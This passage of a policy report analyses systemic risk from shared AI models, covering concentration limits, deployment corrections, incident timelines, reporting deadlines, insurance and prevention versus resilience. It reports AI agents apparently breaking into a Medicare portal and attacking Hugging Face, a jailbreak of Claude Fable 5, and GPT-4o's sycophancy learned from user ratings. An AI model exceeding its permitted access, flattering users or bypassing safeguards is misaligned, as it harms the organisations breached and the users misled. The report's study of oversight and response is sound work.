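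Such an exercise takes senior staff time and requires competing banks to reveal weaknesses to each other. It also tests only the failure its designers thought of. A filter that accepted too many fraudulent payments would cause fewer complaints, so the banks might take longer to notice it.

### Limits on concentration

The most direct tool is a limit on how much can depend on one supplier. International standards set a similar limit for banks, whose exposure to one borrower generally cannot exceed 25% of their core capital. DORA requires financial firms to consider concentration before they sign a contract for a critical function, but it sets no maximum share for a technology supplier.

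The 20 hospitals illustrate the possible benefits and drawbacks of a limit. Suppose the best model has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure in any month, and the second-best has a 1.5 in 100 chance. The table compares two arrangements, assuming the models fail independently.

| Arrangement | Average number of hospitals affected per month | How often all 20 fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 use the best model | 0.20 | Once in 100 months |
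| Ten use each model | 0.25 | Once in about 6,700 months |

The limit increases average harm by a quarter but makes a regional breakdown much rarer. If the models also share a flaw that disables both once in 1,000 months, all 20 hospitals fail together about once in 870 months. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than it would be if the two models failed independently.

A regulator would then have to decide which ten hospitals must use the less reliable model, exposing their patients to more risk in order to reduce the risk to the region as a whole. The regulator would also have to decide what to count, since a model might handle 10% of a region's documents but all of its emergency referrals. A hospital could break the limit without changing anything if a rival model were taken off the market.

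A milder rule would raise the requirements on a supplier as its share grew, much as the most important banks must hold more capital. For example, a provider whose model served more than half of a region's hospitals might have to update those hospitals in separate groups and help pay for a joint exercise. Hospitals would still choose their own models, but the provider would have a reason to care how many of them depended on it.

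### Outside finance

Outside finance, the closest equivalents are rules on cybersecurity and cloud contracts. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage security risks from their suppliers. It also lets EU governments and the Commission jointly assess critical supply chains. In the UK, a cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 proposed letting regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, somewhat as the Treasury does for finance. These measures concentrate on attacks and disruption, so it is less clear how they would apply to a model that keeps running but makes unnoticed errors, such as leaving out the word "not".

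The EU's Data Act makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider and caps the notice they must give at two months. That would help a hospital change supplier, but the Act does not oblige a provider to keep a customer, which was the problem for Cursor. None of these measures creates a register like the one in DORA, so a health ministry would have to ask its hospitals to find out how many of them depended on one model.

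## What can be done once an incident has begun?

Suppose a faulty update has passed every check, and the hospital's summaries have been leaving out the word "not" since Monday night. Somebody has to notice the fault, stop it, restore a working version, warn the people affected, correct the records and decide who pays. These steps overlap in practice, and a provider that finishes each one before starting the next can lose weeks.

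### What a provider can switch off

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, describe what a developer can do if a model that it hosts turns out to be dangerous after release. It can:

- block certain users, or admit only those on an approved list
- limit how often people use the model, for example by capping prompts per hour
- remove or filter functions, such as certain outputs or the ability to act without a person
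- forbid certain uses, such as those where an error could endanger life
- shut the model down

The milder measures let a provider deal with the danger without cutting everyone off. In the invented case, it could forbid summaries of medical letters at once and let the recruitment agency keep drafting advertisements. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, criminals and political groups misuse a model through fast-working agents. The company cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except critical customers, such as emergency services, whom it listed in advance. Without that list, it would have to either tolerate the misuse or slow down an ambulance service.

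Much of the framework therefore concerns preparation. The company should decide in advance what will trigger each measure, who may order it, and what critical customers will use instead. Some triggers may have to be automatic because the failure would unfold too fast for people to meet and decide.

Shutting a model down can break customers' products and, in some industries, cause deaths. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many organisations depended on either. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models that are part of many other products.

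Providers have since adopted some of these measures. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. When a filter blocks a request, an older model answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also proposes scoring each newly discovered jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards) and starting countermeasures as soon as it confirms that one is in the most severe class.

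Developers and regulators have still not agreed on the common approach that O'Brien and colleagues wanted. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only in 2026. CTech reports that OpenAI has acknowledged there is no established standard for what developers should disclose when a model behaves in unintended ways.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). But according to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required this.

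### Four incidents

The table compares four incidents. The CrowdStrike case resembles a bad model update because one supplier's change reached many organisations at once, although it did not involve a faulty AI model. In the Fable 5 case, withdrawing the model caused the disruption.

| Incident | Start | Recognised | Stopped or reversed | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike's security update | 19 July 2024, 04:09 UTC | Within 78 minutes | 05:27 UTC the same day | Crashed computers, some of which needed repair by hand |
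| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | Partial fix on 27 April; old version back about two days later | Advice that people had already followed |
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal | 19 June 2026, Australian time | By 12 August | Portal taken offline on 15 September | A security flaw that had stayed open for months |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | Model released on 9 June 2026 | US government order on 12 June | Model withdrawn the same day, restored on 1 July | Stricter filters that block more harmless requests |

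### Noticing the fault

Nobody can respond to a fault until somebody notices it, and some faults are much easier to notice than others. CrowdStrike's update crashed Windows computers, which nobody could overlook. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

A staged release can't reveal a fault that the first users reward. An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Part of the problem may have been that OpenAI had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It also used such ratings to judge the trial, so a model that had learned to please people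 would tend to do well in it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the measurements looked good. OpenAI then needed two more days of feedback to establish that something was wrong. It now says it will let such judgements block a release even if the measurements are good.

An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without OpenAI or the portal's operators noticing at the time. The agent, which was running without the usual safeguards, had been researching medical spending. It retrieved non-public data and read parts of internal program files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident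 internally by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI was also unaware of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Searching old records is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. By October 2026 the company had notified over 100 organisations. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not written.

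Live monitoring can be much faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. That is one case, described by the company responsible, but 48 hours is much shorter than 54 days.

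### Stopping it and going back

OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update in two steps. Late on Sunday 27 April, it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

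CrowdStrike reversed its update faster, but many of its customers waited longer because computers that had received the update kept crashing. Those that could not stay on long enough to download the correction needed manual repair, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave instructions for it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices were affected. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines. Almost six days after the update, over 97% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, which was within the normal weekly variation in how many machines are online.

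The fault had disabled the channel needed to deliver the repair. An AI service could have a similar weakness if, for example, the only way to stop a company's agents was to send them a message that a faulty agent might ignore. The company would then need a switch outside the agents' control, such as one that cancels their passwords.

Caution about updates did little to protect CrowdStrike's customers. They could choose to run an older version of the main program, and CrowdStrike released new versions in stages, but neither protection applied to the small, frequent content updates, one of which caused the crash. CrowdStrike had relied on an automatic checker, which had a bug, and on the success of earlier updates of the same type. It later promised to release content updates in stages too and to give customers more control over them.

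### When the withdrawal causes the disruption

The Fable 5 case shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model from all its users. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

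In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the government had demanded a restriction on certain users, but Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down. A company that knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving the Americans. But it would have had to collect proof of nationality from every customer beforehand, which many people would reasonably object to.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities when they used their method, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in that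 conclusion. It also complained that the order gave no details of the government's concern, which made the decision hard for anyone else to judge.

The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of between 18 and 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Subscribers could use it within their normal plans only until 7 July, after which they needed paid credits. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned companies not to expect a simple return to business as usual.

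It is unclear how much work customers lost. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have built anything essential on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Nobody could tell customers whether the suspension would last two days or two months, so they did not know whether to wait or start moving to another model. The same order a year after release would have left customers with the same uncertainty and could have done far more damage.

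### Why nobody can recall published weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly published models from their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them. Every measure they list depends on users reaching the model through the provider. If a hospital runs its own copy, the developer doesn't receive the hospital's requests and so can't refuse them.

CrowdStrike's software also ran on its customers' own machines, but it regularly checked for updates, so the company could send a correction to any machine that stayed on. A file of model weights does not check for updates, so its developer cannot correct copies this way. The developer can remove the file from a public repository, but this stops only new downloads from that repository. The developer can also withdraw the licence, but this works only if the holder complies or a court can find and compel them.

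Developers can still limit some of the harm. Many people use open models through companies that host them, and those companies can take a model down. Other holders may replace their copies if they hear about the fault. Suppose that 10,000 organisations hold a copy and 95% of them replace it, leaving 500 faulty copies. This removes most of the harm if the fault is that the model drops the word "not", but almost none if the model can help to make a weapon. Anyone who wants the weapon will keep their copy, and a single copy of the model can be used to make more copies.

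Theft would put a closed model in the same position. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, somebody leaks a company's weights, and attackers use the leaked model to find ways round the filters of a rival's hosted model. The rival can do nothing about the leaked copies, so it shuts down its own model, uses a copy of the leaked one to train better defences, and then restores its service. When a model cannot be recalled, responders have to concentrate on protecting whatever it might be used to attack.

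### Telling the people affected

After recording the Medicare breach, OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident on 19 September.

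The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the breach, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it without an account or password. An earlier warning would therefore have helped prevent further breaches, though it could not have undone this one.

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his later view that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". A very early warning may be wrong and can cause needless alarm. But to start checking, Services Australia only needed to know which server had the flaw, and it took the portal offline within a week of the email.

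Governments have begun to set deadlines for reports to the authorities.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | When the provider learns that its model was involved | The same authorities |
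| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident or the risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority |

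The Californian deadlines come from the statute as the California Legislature passed it, New York's 72-hour deadline from the text published by the New York State Senate, and New York's 24-hour rule from PolicyRisk's summary. A developer does not need to finish its investigation to meet these deadlines. According to IRMI, a New York report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

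If these rules had covered the Medicare breach and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 15 August under New York's rule and 27 August under California's. Its email on 10 September would have missed both deadlines. But neither law would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach.

The breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway. The definition in the New York State Senate's text begins with unauthorised access to a model's weights. California's definition is also narrow, mainly covering deaths and injuries, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. An agent that reads a government's files without hurting anyone does not clearly fit. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

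These reports also go to a public authority, which may not be the organisation that needs to act. A report to an office in California would not by itself have led Services Australia to close its portal. The bank, the hospital and the recruiter in the invented case would also need a warning from the provider, or from an authority that knew who the provider's customers were. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to a summary by the California Legislature. This may encourage companies to be frank, but it also keeps the details from others whose systems have the same fault. The state's first annual report on such incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A yearly report can help developers design better tests but comes too late to stop a spreading fault.

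Penalties are modest for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can demand up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a New York State Senate bill. By comparison, OpenAI was spending more than $1 million every two days to look for past incidents.

### Repairing what the fault left behind

Restoring the old model does not correct the documents that the faulty one produced. Suppose the hospital summarises 400 letters a day, and staff take five minutes to check each summary against the original. Each day the fault goes unnoticed then adds more than 33 hours of checking. After four days, staff would have 1,600 summaries to check, which would take about 133 hours. After 30 days, which is how long one of the Claude faults in 2025 went unnoticed, they would have 12,000 to check, which would take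 1,000 hours.

The hospital can do this only if it kept the original letters and recorded which model version wrote each summary. The provider's records also help. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks, and says this has reduced its goodwill with customers. A hospital might well prefer a provider that deletes patients' letters at once, but would then have to keep its own records.

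Some harm cannot be undone. If a patient has already received penicillin because of a wrong summary, checking the remaining letters protects other people but doesn't help that patient. Similarly, OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, but could not take back any advice that had led somebody to end a relationship or stop a treatment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a very rare effect could have involved many people. OpenAI has not reported how many acted on such advice.

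### Compensation and insurance

When harm is irreversible, money may be the only remedy left. The hospital might first ask its supplier to pay. In *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, written for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, Hill and Pocock say that contracts often cap a technology supplier's liability, while courts and regulators increasingly hold the organisation that uses the AI responsible. If the hospital pays $20,000 a year for its software and the contract caps damages at one year's fees, an error that costs $500,000 leaves the hospital with a loss of $480,000.

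Insurance could cover the difference, but it works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 organisations each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of an AI error that costs $100,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and between 70 and 130 in nearly every year. A premium of $1,300 per customer brings in $13 million, enough to pay 130 claims.

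Now suppose that all 10,000 customers rely on one model, and that the only danger is a fault in it that affects all of them, again with a 1 in 100 chance each year. The average loss per customer is still $1,000 a year, but there are no claims in most years and 10,000 claims, worth $1 billion in total, when the fault occurs. Collecting $13 million a year in premiums, the insurer would need about 77 years to raise that much, and there is a 54% chance that the fault would occur in that time. Adding customers who use the same model would not help, because the potential loss would grow in proportion to the premiums.

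Insurers have long covered hurricanes and earthquakes, which also produce many claims at once. They cope partly by selling policies in different regions and partly by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer with customers in Florida and Japan can expect that a hurricane in Florida will not damage houses in Japan. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the broker sees AI as different because natural catastrophes have clearer limits in space and time. A flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, so spreading the risk across regions would offer less protection.

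Gallagher Re also finds that existing policies often do not address losses from false outputs, discriminatory decisions or contaminated training data, and notes that some insurers have started to sell separate AI cover. Mixides (2026) reports that Gallagher Re wrote the paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which provides AI insurance. The paper gives the industry's own view, and companies that arrange or sell cover benefit when readers conclude that they need more of it. The argument about correlated claims does not depend on that commercial interest, because it follows from the arithmetic.

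An insurer can protect itself by capping what it will pay for any one event, as Martin Eling recommends. With a cap of $100 million in the example, the insurer would be more likely to survive the fault, but each of the 10,000 customers would receive only $10,000 for a loss of $100,000. Customers would still have good cover for independent errors, which would hardly ever reach the cap.

Pricing is difficult too, because insurers know little about how often such faults occur. In a later report, Gallagher Re argued that insurers without independent access to the models could charge extra for their own uncertainty, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. A hospital with a reliable model and a tested fallback might then pay as much as one with neither.

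## Should prevention or the capacity to recover come first?

A hospital with a fixed budget may have to choose between testing each update to an AI model more thoroughly and keeping enough staff to take over when the model fails. Providers and governments face a similar choice. Writers on risk have disagreed for decades about whether prevention or recovery should get money and attention first, though few would give up either entirely.

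### The same budget, two answers

In an invented example, a region's hospitals share a model that has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year. A failure causes a loss of 100 units, so the expected loss is 2 units a year. Of the 100 units, 60 are recoverable, for instance because staff can recheck documents and rebook appointments.

A response plan costs 0.3 a year and recovers 80% of the recoverable loss, or 48 per failure. On average it saves 0.96 a year, more than three times what it costs. Better testing costs 0.5 a year and halves the chance of failure, which would save 1.0 a year without the response plan. With the plan in place, a failure costs the hospitals only 52, so testing saves 0.52 a year, barely more than it costs.

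Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 is recoverable. The response plan then saves 0.16 a year, which is less than it costs, while testing still saves 1.0. The table gives the yearly total of spending and expected loss.

| Measures | 60 of 100 recoverable | 10 of 100 recoverable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Response plan only | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Better testing only | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Both | 1.32 | 1.72 |

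At these prices, testing alone is cheapest if less than 37.5 of the 100 is recoverable, and the response plan alone is cheapest if more than 62.5 is. Between those values, having both is best. Each measure makes the other less valuable, because testing leaves fewer losses to recover and the response plan reduces the loss that testing would avoid by preventing a failure.

The hospitals in the example know what kind of failure to test for, how likely it is and how much the tests would help. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone knows such things in advance.

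### Wildavsky's case for resilience

In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky write that prevention, which they call anticipation, requires people to know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people usually lack this knowledge. Resilience requires less foresight, but it depends more on general resources such as knowledge, money, good communication and capable organisations. A nurse who can read referral letters is useful when the model drops the word "not", and also during a power cut or an epidemic, whereas a test for missing negations helps only with the first.

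Wildavsky (1979) argued in *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that excessive prevention can itself be dangerous. People can imagine far more harms than have occurred, so guarding against all of them would use up the resources needed for a response. The expense would also drive out small organisations and leave a few large ones that all react the same way. Accidents would become rarer, but an unexpected one would be more likely to end in catastrophe. In AI, the equivalent danger is monoculture. If only three companies can afford the tests that the law requires before release, more hospitals will share a model.

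Wildavsky also thought that people learn mainly from mistakes, and that a rule against trying anything without a guarantee of safety would stop this learning. His argument is persuasive if the first mistakes are small. But when a provider sends an update to all its customers at once, the first mistake can affect every one of them. A staged release is closer to the trial and error he had in mind.

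He still saw a need for some prevention. He wrote in his letter that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond, and he wanted to guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. The same reasoning would support a limit on a dominant AI model, which is a preventive measure. Wildavsky, who developed the theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), also accepted there that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he considered resilience the better strategy in most cases.

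### Restricting models or protecting their targets

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a related case against most "nonproliferation" policies in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). These policies limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the publication of model weights. The techniques for building these models are widely known and training costs keep falling, so the limits would become harder to enforce. The limits would also leave fewer providers, and attackers could exploit a weakness in one model across every product that used it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If somebody leaked a restricted model, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

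Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where an attack does its damage. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender is marketing a product or stealing passwords, but an email filter or a browser warning can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Defenders can also use capable models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, so restricting those models may weaken defenders too.

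Their idea of resilience includes both the ability to recover from a shock and making harm less likely when one occurs. Some of the measures they favour, such as better email filters, work before anyone is harmed. Much of their disagreement with supporters of restrictions is therefore about where prevention should take place.

Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers, so governments may have to stop companies from selling some models. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A restriction would therefore delay access to dangerous abilities by only those months unless governments kept extending it to open models, paid access and perhaps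 research. They ask supporters of the restriction to say where they would stop extending it.

They also concede that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limits on access might help in the short run. They expect that AI may favour attackers for a time, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk. They admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, partly because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive can impose a restriction alone. This is a serious practical difficulty for their proposal, because a plan to improve security at every hospital protects few patients if most hospitals never carry it out. In that case, a restriction that lasts six months may be better than nothing.

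The events of July 2026 give both sides some support. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that organisations would trust an AI system with important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less critical work. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had given them such a role. But Hugging Face's own monitoring, the type of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, stopped the attack.

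Most of their argument concerns people who misuse AI. It applies less well to a provider's faulty update, because the provider can stop the update from reaching its customers no matter what its rivals publish.

### Harm that nobody is left to repair

Supporters of prevention often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under San Francisco's 2003 version, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to postpone protective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. If the damage itself is the only conclusive evidence of a danger, waiting for that evidence means acting too late to prevent damage that nobody can undo.

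Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that the principle ignores the harm that a preventive measure can do. If a regulator delays a model that helps doctors read scans, then approves it a year later because it turns out to be safe, some patients will have died in the meantime because a doctor missed a tumour. Delay can therefore do irreversible harm too. The objection shows that the regulator has to compare harms on both sides, but prevention may still be the better choice, especially if the model could injure people in every hospital on the same day.

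Shared failures also strengthen the case for prevention, because recovery usually depends on somebody who is still able to help. Suppose a region has 20 hospitals of equal size, each with room for 5% more patients. If one closes, the other 19 can take 95% of its patients. If ten close at once, the other ten can take only 5% of the displaced patients, and if all 20 close, there is no room for anyone. The harm at each closed hospital is the same in all three cases, but the region can make up for less of it when more hospitals close together.

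A government that judged its capacity to recover by single failures would therefore be far too optimistic about a shared one. Nagaraj and Lee reach the most pessimistic result, that no response, however fast, lowers the losses from a shared fault that causes immediate, irreversible harm. Wildavsky's warning about overloading the capacity to respond gives similar grounds for caution, although he didn't apply it to hospitals.

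### Paying afterwards or following rules beforehand

The law can encourage prevention without prescribing it, by making whoever causes harm pay for it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in a journal the following year, identifies four conditions that decide whether this works better than safety regulation:

- who knows more about the risk, the authority or the private parties
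- whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it
- whether that party might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

He was writing about accidents in general, but the conditions can also apply to a model provider. The provider knows most about how it trained and tested its model. This favours liability, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the provider. However, a regulator that receives incident reports from every provider may learn of a shared danger before any of them does.

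The next two conditions are less favourable to liability. In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, describes them with a simple formula. A party that could cause harm h, owns assets y and would face a lawsuit with probability q takes care as if the harm were only

q × min(h, y)

Suppose a fault in a model would cost customers $1 billion, and a test costing $4 million would cut the yearly chance of the fault from 2% to 1%. The test would save customers $10 million a year on average, so it is worthwhile. But if the provider has assets of $600 million and only a 50% chance of being sued, it expects to save itself 1% × 0.5 × $600 million, or $3 million, which is less than the test costs, so it has no financial reason to run it.

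The chance of a lawsuit could easily be that low. Some victims never learn that a model was involved, and if thousands of people each lose a small amount, few will find it worth suing. Contracts that cap damages also make customers less likely to sue.

Regulation avoids this problem but creates another. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot measure each party's risk, so it has to set one standard for all. Less dangerous companies then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little. If the law required the $4 million test from a provider whose model could cause only $100 million of damage, the test would prevent an average of $1 million in damage.

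For this reason he usually favours using both. The regulator sets a moderate minimum, and the threat of liability leads the riskier companies to do more. If liability is too weak to have that effect, it adds nothing, and only regulation can control the risk. Liability is probably too weak for a failure that affects a whole region, because the damage may exceed what the provider owns and victims may be unable to trace its cause. It is much better suited to a wrong summary at one hospital, with a known cause and one injured patient.

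The fourth condition is running costs, which generally favour liability when accidents are rare. Courts act only after somebody is harmed, while inspectors also have to visit companies that never cause harm. But one fault in a shared model could lead to 10,000 lawsuits in the same year.

### Can safeguards cause accidents?

Liability and regulation both rely on the idea that more care leads to fewer accidents. The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted this for certain technologies, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand at the time. He called it tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to intervene. A new safety device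 may prevent one type of failure, but it also adds a part that can interact with the rest. In a chapter of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky considered whether extra safety devices make nuclear plants safer.

Recent incidents fit parts of this account. The CrowdStrike software that crashed Windows computers in 2024 was a security product, and safeguards against misuse hampered the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found each other through a software store that nobody had intended as a link between them.

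Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. These organisations train constantly, keep backups, look closely at small errors and let junior staff stop an operation, as on American carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt flight operations.

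By this standard, OpenAI had a chance to prevent the July attack. A high-reliability organisation would probably have treated the warning signs in May and June as a reason to stop the test and investigate. A supporter of Perrow could answer that warnings look much clearer afterwards than they did at the time, among all the false alarms.

It is also uncertain whether AI developers could copy an aircraft carrier's methods. A carrier's crew can practise the same landing thousands of times, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail differently.

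Accident records don't easily settle the argument. If a system has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident each month, it has about a 37% chance of running for 100 months without one. Its managers might then sincerely credit their safety culture for what was luck.

Lodge (2009), citing Perrow, points out that different technologies require different organisational responses to such accidents. How tightly AI systems are coupled is partly a choice. Updating the systems in a region's hospitals in separate groups loosens the coupling, which is useful whether Perrow or the Berkeley researchers are right.

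### Too early to know, too late to change

Whether a government chooses prevention or response may also depend on when it acts. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can still control a technology in its early stages but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

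*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life. Waiting for good evidence therefore usually means waiting until many organisations depend on the technology. For example, a hospital that has just started using a model to summarise letters can stop using it in an afternoon, but has little idea how often it makes dangerous mistakes. Five years later, the hospital may know the error rate precisely and have no staff left who used to read the letters.

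Collingridge thought control was still possible. As Genus and Stirling describe it, he wanted decisions that people could correct later, which meant keeping several technical options open and making a technology less sensitive to error. He preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure, but the most capable AI models are close to the second kind.

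His approach is a form of prevention that needs less foresight than Wildavsky feared. A regulator can require hospitals to keep a working alternative without predicting which error a model will make. But the alternative costs money every year, and it can't help a patient killed by the first error.

### What evidence would change the answer?

In the invented example, changing the share of harm that is recoverable reverses the answer, but there is little data on that share for AI. Public accounts of incidents tend to describe the cause and the technical repair in detail, but rarely cover what was still wrong a year later or what it cost to put the rest right. Follow-up reports could supply this information for past incidents. Shared failures have been less common, so joint exercises could help show how much recovery suffers when many organisations need the same staff, contractors and spare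 computers. If the organisations still recovered most of the loss, money for response plans would be well spent. If recovery collapsed as it does among the 20 hospitals, prevention should come first.

Disagreements about foresight are also partly testable. Researchers could compare the risks that providers list before a release with the incidents that follow, and count how many of those incidents were on the list. The share that nobody foresaw affects whether testing is worth its cost. Suppose that half of the failures in the cost example are of a kind nobody thought of, so that testing reduces only the other half. The yearly chance of failure then falls from 2% to 1.5%, and testing saves 0.5, which equals its cost. With the response plan in place and 60 recoverable, it would save only 0.26.

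Anyone comparing lists of predicted risks with later incidents would have to decide how specific an entry must be to count as foresight. OpenAI's list included cyberattacks well before July 2026. That is enough if a general category counts, but not if the list had to mention that a test of hacking skills could itself lead to an attack. A fair comparison would count only warnings precise enough for someone to act on.

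Preventive controls also cause losses when they stop harmless activity. If better testing delayed useful updates at a cost of 0.6 a year, its total cost would rise to 1.1, more than the 1.0 it saves, even if almost nothing were recoverable. For a filter, people can review a random sample of blocked requests and count how many were harmless. It is much harder to tell whether a withheld model would have done any damage. The closest thing to a test is another developer releasing a comparable model with similar safeguards. Response plans also produce false alarms, such as when a hospital switches off a model that was working normally.

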